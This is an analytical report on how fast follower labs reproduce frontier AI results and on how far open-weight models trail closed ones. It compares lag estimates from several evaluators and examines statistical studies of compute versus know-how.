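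According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related protein sequences and that another part of the network turned the result into a three-dimensional structure. They did not know the exact architecture, the error measures that guided training or DeepMind's other training techniques.

On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural similarity and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI very roughly estimated that RoseTTAFold took half as much training compute. A small team therefore reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months, though the details it lacked probably accounted for some of the remaining difference. RoseTTAFold's training run used 64 chips for four weeks, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford but which would not have been enough to train GPT-3.

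### GPT-4

OpenAI did not describe how it trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, so followers had to match its capability without a published method. Nine months later, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which scored higher than GPT-4 on most of the tests Google reported. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also scored higher on most of its reported tests when it came out in March 2024, 12 months after GPT-4.

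Developers of open-weight models took longer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 reached about GPT-4's level in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, nearly twice what GPT-4 probably took. DeepSeek-V3 followed 21 months after GPT-4's release and, by the usual rule of thumb, needed less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. A follower could therefore catch up sooner by using more compute, or later with less compute and better methods.

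None of this shows how long it took to work out what OpenAI had done. Google had its own language-model researchers and plenty of chips, and may have matched GPT-4 by other means.

### o1 and the first rival reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlined how the company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering, in which it could correct its mistakes and switch approaches. Two charts showed that accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

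OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored attempts. It published a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the full text from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Chinese developers released rival models within about ten weeks of o1-preview's release. In November, Moonshot released K0-math. KrASIA reported that in Moonshot's own tests, the model reached 83% of the AIME score of o1-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's series. On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview and said it performed as well as o1-preview on two mathematics tests. *Reasoning Revealed* reported that DeepSeek's model beat o1-preview on both tests and slightly beat it in programming contests, but did worse on science questions, practical coding tasks and logic puzzles. R1-Lite-Preview's AIME accuracy rose from 21% when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens to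 66.7% when it used more than 100,000, so DeepSeek had reproduced the improvement with longer reasoning shown in one of OpenAI's charts.

A week later Alibaba released a preview of QwQ, which the software developer Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described as "clearly inspired by" o1. Google released its first model of this kind on 19 December (Willison, 2024, *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”*). DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out within hours of each other on 20 January 2025, according to Labenz in *Emergency Pod*.

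| Model | Release | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 52.5% | Below o1-preview |
| Alibaba QwQ preview | 27 November 2024 | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 (scores published in September) | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 35.5% | 58.6% |
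| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 77.5% | No figure |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, updated | 21 January 2025 | 73.3% | 74.2% |

Followers took a little over two months to match o1-preview in mathematics and a little over four to come close to the full o1 across many subjects. An AIME exam has only 15 problems, so gaps of a few points mean little. *Gemini Thinks Faster* reported that Google's updated model more than doubled its AIME score in about a month. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reported that R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* listed scores of 141 for o1, 139 for R1 and 134 for Google's updated model on Epoch's broader index.

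DeepSeek had a head start because it had published GRPO, the algorithm it used for R1, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details. Copying o1 would have been harder than usual because OpenAI hid its reasoning.

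A lab can also understand a method well before it releases a model that uses it. Epoch AI repeated a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic did not release one until February 2025. If the rumour is true, a leading lab with the right staff and software needed only days or weeks to get the method working and spent the other months making a product.

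### Groups that could read R1's recipe

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published how it had trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released TinyZero, which cheaply reproduced R1-Zero's behaviour in a small model that played a number game. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several other projects, including work on small models by a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and a tutorial by Datawhale, a Chinese online community.

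Larger reproductions of DeepSeek's R1-Zero method took a few months. DeepSeek had tested the method on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and scored 47.0% on AIME, which gave others a target. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected the scores of groups that started from the same model. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1%. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scored 50.0% in March, about two months after R1, and ByteDance's VAPO reached 60.4% soon afterwards. Xiaomi scored 56.4% with a model of only seven billion parameters.

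The DAPO team had the GRPO algorithm and a target, but they had to work out details that the first version of the R1 paper had omitted. Their first attempt scored only 30%, and they needed several changes to reach 50%.

None of these results amounted to rebuilding R1, which started from a model about 20 times as large. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the score closest to R1's was 79.7%, from the Chinese company Skywork, which had further trained a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers.

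Groups with the recipe took about as long as DeepSeek had taken without it, but DeepSeek was an unusually strong lab that was already working on the problem, while many of the later groups were universities or volunteers. Publication seems to have let many more groups do this kind of training, but to have done little to speed up the best of them.

### Gold-medal mathematics

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their models had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems with written proofs. Neither lab could have copied the other in two days, so both must have developed their methods separately or drawn on ideas already circulating.

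DeepSeek matched the result four months later with a new 685-billion-parameter model that anyone could download, which Willison (2025) described on 27 November in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*. With a lot of computing time, the model reached gold-medal level on the same olympiad. It also got a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates.

OpenAI and Google had disclosed little about their methods. Proofs are harder to score than numerical answers because a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. DeepSeek trained one model to find flaws in proofs, then used its judgments as the reward for training a second model to write proofs. DeepSeek later published the technique.

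DeepSeek's test was easier in one respect, because the problems and their solutions had been public for four months, while OpenAI and Google had tested their models before solutions could have entered the training data. Still, the Putnam result suggests that DeepSeek's model was strong in general.

### Why an announcement helps rivals

OpenAI, Google and DeepMind disclosed few details in these cases, but rivals learned that the approaches worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Once a lab knows something is possible, it can put much more effort into doing it.

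The reason is partly financial. Suppose a lab thinks an idea has a 20% chance of working, an attempt would cost $50 million and success would be worth $150 million. The expected return is $30 million, which is less than the attempt would cost. If a competitor then shows that the idea works, the lab might raise its estimate of its own chance of success to 70%. The expected return becomes $105 million, so the attempt is worth paying for, even though nobody at the lab has learned how to do it.

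According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. They seem to have been slower because they did not realise how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improved with scale. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped followers up most, ahead of donated compute. He estimated that if OpenAI had kept its results secret, another developer would have discovered either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

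An announcement can also narrow the range of methods other labs consider. Before o1, a lab that wanted better reasoning could have spent its money on larger models, more data or many other ideas. OpenAI's charts pointed to reinforcement learning and longer thinking. They left much unexplained, and many outsiders thought that o1 used tree search, in which a program explores many possible next steps and keeps the promising ones. DeepSeek tried tree search and gave it up. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that matched o1 on mathematics using a simpler method without tree search.

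A lab that sells access to a new model can keep its training method secret, but customers will soon learn what the model can do. To hide those capabilities from rivals, the lab has to delay the release, as OpenAI did with o1, and forgo the revenue in the meantime.

### How much hardware researchers need to rediscover a method

A follower that knows what is possible may be able to find a method by experiment, if it has enough chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was studying whether limits on computing power would slow AI research.

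He listed 36 pretraining innovations from the two models. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the introducing paper's experiments, including those that tested variations. He separately estimated the speed of the hardware. For example, Google's researchers tested the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

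Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips because they were designed to divide work among chips.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various limits. Capping total operations at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about as many innovations as limiting researchers to eight H100s.

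The hardware figure is less certain than it seems, because 13 of the 36 entries in his table have no estimate of hardware speed. Of the other 23, 14 fall within the limit of eight H100s. If all 13 had needed more, the share within the limit would be 39%. DeepSeek's latent attention is one of the 13. Its experiments took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which would take eight H100s about a year and a half at 40% of their top speed. The transformer experiments would take about three and a half hours on the same hardware.

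Barnett acknowledged that published papers leave out failed experiments, so the researchers probably used more compute than he counted. His figures also exclude later tests at larger scale, secret methods at the leading labs and all of post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind o1. But researchers with fewer chips might have designed experiments that needed less compute, or run them for longer.

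Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated, by extrapolating from smaller experiments, that the switch from an older network design to transformers and the use of the Chinchilla scaling laws could together explain most algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023. Both gave bigger gains at larger scale. By Barnett's figures, the first transformer experiments fit easily on one machine, but the Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as many operations. A small group might therefore have rediscovered transformers but not the Chinchilla scaling laws.

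A group with good people could therefore plausibly rediscover many methods without a leak. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's table and universities only seven, even though universities could have afforded many of the experiments. The computation required is also rising. Among innovations where it could be measured, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projected that the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

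### Whether reproduction times are getting shorter

The table counts from the first public demonstration. The last column shows what the follower could have learned from the leading lab.

| First demonstration | Follower's result | Months | Published information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, finished December 2020 | 7 | Detailed paper |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | Detailed paper |
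| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (less accurate) | 7 | Outline |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 9 | Almost none |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 | Almost none |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 16 | Almost none |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 (mathematics) | 2 | General idea |
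| o1 scores, September 2024 | R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | 4 | General idea |
| R1-Zero's method, January 2025 | DAPO, March 2025 (smaller model) | 2 | Detailed paper |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4 | Very little |

Followers have clearly taken less time in the cases since late 2024, but the work was different. Reproducing GPT-3 or GPT-4 meant pretraining a very large model, while the later cases were mostly post-training, which a lab could apply fairly cheaply to a model it already had. The cases leave out methods that followers tried and failed to reproduce, and any that the leading labs have kept secret.

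The trend looks much weaker if the lag is measured from when the leading lab first had the result. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months, which brings the lag to Gopher to at least 11 months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 16 months before Google announced Gemini Ultra. It had an early form of o1 about ten months before announcing it, so DeepSeek was 12 to 14 months behind. These figures are rough, partly because OpenAI was still improving o1 during those ten months, but they show no clear decline in the lag between 2020 and 2025.

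Followers now seem to need only a few months to reproduce a new post-training method once they know it works. It is harder to tell whether they have also become faster at reproducing advances in large-scale pretraining, since the latest such case in the table began in March 2023.

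## The gap in months between leading and following models

Capability lag is the number of months between a leading model reaching a measured level of capability and a follower's model reaching it. It compares whole models rather than single methods. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. These groups only roughly match followers and leaders, but outsiders can test both kinds of model.

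### How to calculate the lag

Suppose a follower releases a model on date $D$, and the model scores $S$ on some test. An analyst then looks up $T$, the earliest date on which a leading model scored $S$ or more, and subtracts:

$$\text{lag}(S) = D - T$$

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the gap using Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

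The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't indicate how long followers would need to reach that score, because Claude Fable 5 had only just reached it. The lag at that level can be measured only once an open-weight model gets there, so a method that followers find very hard to copy doesn't affect the measured lag until one of them succeeds.

A single release can also change the measured lag by months. Of the 324 open-weight models in the same analysis, only 23 beat every earlier open-weight model. Their lags since 2023 ranged from 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 9.8 months, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. Less than a month after V3, DeepSeek's R1 cut the lag on several tests to about four months. The oldest lags are the least reliable because the index uses hard modern tests on which all 2023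 models score poorly.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the leading models. In October 2025, it used its Capabilities Index to calculate an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. This average also covers 2023 and 2024, so much of the drop from a year probably comes from the change in method.

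The gap varies widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method to produce a new estimate of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Under this method, the lag grows by a day for every day that passes without a better open-weight model. The simple formula measures the lag only on the day of a release, when it is shortest.

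The measured lag depends on how "significantly better" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this rule, a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

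The gap in points also suggests that four months is too low an estimate. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch's later estimates cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index of cybersecurity skills, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. These tests measure different things from the general index, so they do not show that the general lag has grown since May.

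But the same lag may now mean a bigger difference in ability. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in April 2026, nine points more than GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. By November, Epoch AI had scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, 15 points more in less than seven months. The comparison is rough because Epoch revises old scores as new results come in.

### Public and private tests

The measured lag depends heavily on whether developers could see the test in advance. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set a series of score thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and about eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not publicly available.

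The most likely reason is that open-weight developers train harder for public tests. They can write practice tasks that closely resemble the test questions, or fail to remove those questions from their training data. Closed developers can do the same, but they have more paying customers to learn from and may care less about benchmark scores.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, and closed models had received some questions from another private benchmark through their developers' own servers. Either could have raised the closed models' scores. Some testers also ran Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The figure is also less reliable because few benchmarks had tested every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements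 were still usable, and people overruled it in several cases.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided some of these problems in its evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. Two months later it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but also lagged behind the leading American models.

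CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results. It had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ depends only on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the task's difficulty $\delta_j$:

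$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI scored the models' abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The closest match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

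DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. When CAISI tested V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, it scored 74%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Test difficulty, as well as secrecy, could explain this contrast, because a harder test leaves more room for scores to differ. Both models scored at least 96% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, so their scores on each could differ by at most four percentage points.

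### Different answers for the same model

GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai made a stronger claim, that the model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then only two months old, and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

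Another comparison, using different tests, also put GLM-5.2 six months behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued that each benchmark suits the models of its own time. They therefore divided the history of language models into three eras, chose new tests for each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading model.

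In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, catching up took 8.5 months. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are too few to establish such a trend, and six months is well over half of 8.5 months. The starting figure also depends on which tests are used, since R1 came close to the full o1 across many subjects after only four months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend, with the lag smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and growing afterwards.

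### Cybersecurity skills

Governments have studied the lag in cybersecurity closely because it is how long defenders have before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a lag of four to seven months in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

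The lag was longer for longer tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considered this weaker evidence for two reasons. It had few such networks, and a model may get stuck either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

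AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the much larger advances of April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. No open-weight model had reached that level, so AISI could not yet measure the lag.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the strongest American models in a July test of cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing. The strongest models did so in about 20.

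Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in Z.ai's own tests, only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better at exploiting software flaws. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was the first model able to do this.

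About four months separated the two announcements, less than the six- to seven-month gap Barry found on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Both figures could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of task as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

### Unreleased models and the choice of models to compare

Analysts usually measure the lag from the date a leading lab releases a model, although the lab may have had it for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and o1. Cloutier and colleagues assumed that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. On that assumption, measuring from the end of training instead of Fable 5's release would make the lag almost four months longer. But followers also take time to test and release their models, so the lag should be adjusted only by the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's.

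A comparison limited to publicly available models can miss the strongest one. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity defenders but did not release it to the public. It scored 57% on CAISI's test of exploiting browser flaws, while GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Epoch AI acknowledged that unreleased models and training for public tests both make the measured lag too short.

Comparing only the best open-weight model with the best closed one can make followers look faster or slower than they are. Followers in general look faster, because a handful of Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and most other developers are further behind. But the comparison also overlooks followers that keep their models closed, because it treats every closed model as a leading one. Meta's closed model Muse Spark, for example, scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April 2026, two months after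 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3.

The leading side also combines several labs, none of which is always ahead. In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first, while Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored lower. So even a lab with Google's staff and computing power can trail the best model.

| Estimate | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3.5 |
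| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, near-ties count as caught up | 4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, follower must score higher | 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and private tests | 8 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis' index | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, public and private tests | 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, agent tests | 4.8 to 6 |
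| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 |

Six to eight months seems the most reasonable estimate of how far the best open-weight models trailed the leading released models in general ability in 2026. Most of the shorter estimates rely on public tests or count near-ties as catching up, and the ten-month figure comes from private tests that may favour closed models. The lag behind the leading labs' unreleased models was longer, perhaps by a few months.

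A follower could usually build a model about as good as the best one available six to eight months earlier, though not necessarily by the same methods.

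## How much of the gap is know-how rather than computing power or copied outputs

The best open-weight models trailed the leading released models by about six to eight months in 2026. A follower may lose time because it doesn't yet know that a method works, because it can't get the method to work, because it has to wait for chips, or because training takes months:

$$\text{delay} = t_{\text{learn}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{train}}$$

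Only the first two terms depend mainly on know-how.

### A follower that knows everything can still trail

Suppose a leading lab releases a model that took three months to train with a new method. One follower has only public hints about the method. A second receives the complete recipe and code on release day. A third receives them too, but has only a tenth as many chips as the leading lab used. The estimates below, in months, are made up but plausible.

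| Part of the delay | Public hints | Full recipe | Full recipe, a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that the method works | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Getting it to work | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding the compute | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Running the training | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Total months | 9 | 5 | 30 |

The second follower has all the know-how and still trails by five months. The third would need two and a half years to repeat the run, so in practice it would train a smaller, worse model. Three months is a realistic length for a large run. Outside estimates are usually three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Parts of the delay can also overlap, since a lab can order chips while its researchers are still experimenting.

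Getting a method to work takes compute as well as skill, because researchers have to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress depends on research labour $L$ and research compute $K$:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

A lab with equally good staff but a tenth of the leader's compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed, so three months of the leader's work would take it eight and a half months. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much research labour. The exponents behind these estimates are rough, but a follower that is short of chips will probably also gain know-how more slowly.

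Getting the full benefit of a method may also take far longer than getting it to work at all. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggested that this was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later. That explanation is a conjecture, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with research. If it is right, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to get this gain, even though both had plenty of compute and Anthropic had reportedly reproduced the basic method within weeks.

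### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from know-how statistically. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

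$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, corrected for guessing. The left side turns the score into log-odds, because a model that scores 90% has less room to improve than one that scores 50%. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline, which is a small developer in the earliest period.

The next term measures the effect of compute, $c_i$, which Mertens and colleagues estimated as six operations per parameter per token of training text. They found $\beta_c$ to be 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

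The term $\delta_t$ is progress shared by all developers, with one value for each of the three release periods $t$. The term $\nu_j$ is the developer's own advantage, or "secret sauce", with one value for each developer $j$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to each model and covers whatever the other terms don't explain.

Dividing any of these effects by $\beta_c$ converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. Shared progress in the last period was 0.692, which gives

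$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar developer in the last period, which began in July 2024. The estimate for the middle period was just as high, so the regression shows no further shared gain between the middle and last periods.

Developers differed much more widely. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after accounting for compute and release period.

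Compute mattered most at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. In the regression, compute accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, summarised in the study as 80 to 90%. Compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, which added 2.9 to the log-odds. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer's advantage added 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. Compute alone could therefore account for more than the whole increase.

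Know-how mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to that drop.

### What the regression can miss

The regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If a lab was inefficient in 2023 and excellent by 2025, its improvement shows up in the model-specific term. That term explained 47% of the variation across all 809 models, compared with 32% for compute and 14% for the developer. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that it may include new methods that only one company had, so know-how could account for considerably more than 14% of the variation.

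The regression also counts the skill needed to use compute as part of compute's effect. A team that can't keep thousands of chips working together never finishes its large model, so that model is missing from the data, which show only that developers with large models got high scores.

The estimates for the leading labs are too uncertain to show whether they have an advantage. OpenAI's developer effect was equivalent to about ten times the compute of a small developer, but its standard error was nearly as large as the effect, so the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

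Some of what the study calls secret sauce is compute used to train another model. The smallest major-developer model to reach 15% was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The 50-fold saving leaves out the compute that went into the larger model.

The frontier result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, and the study used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4. If that estimate is far too high, the regression would overstate the effect of compute and make GPT-4.5 look unusually inefficient, which is how it looked in the study.

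Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the main driver of progress at the frontier. The best model left in the analysis was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. But their compute figure for V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, matches the result of counting all 671 billion of its parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual method, which counts only those, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one eighteenth as many.

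On the lower count, compute rose only about fourfold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3. At the regression's rate, that explains about a quarter of the rise in log-odds. Recounting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the rate, so a quarter is not a corrected estimate. But it makes the 80 to 90% figure look much less secure, at least for a follower as efficient as DeepSeek.

The study also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. Adding them lowered the estimated contribution of compute to progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, two months after R1's release, so they cover almost none of the period when developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

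### Anthropic's view that algorithms dominate

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

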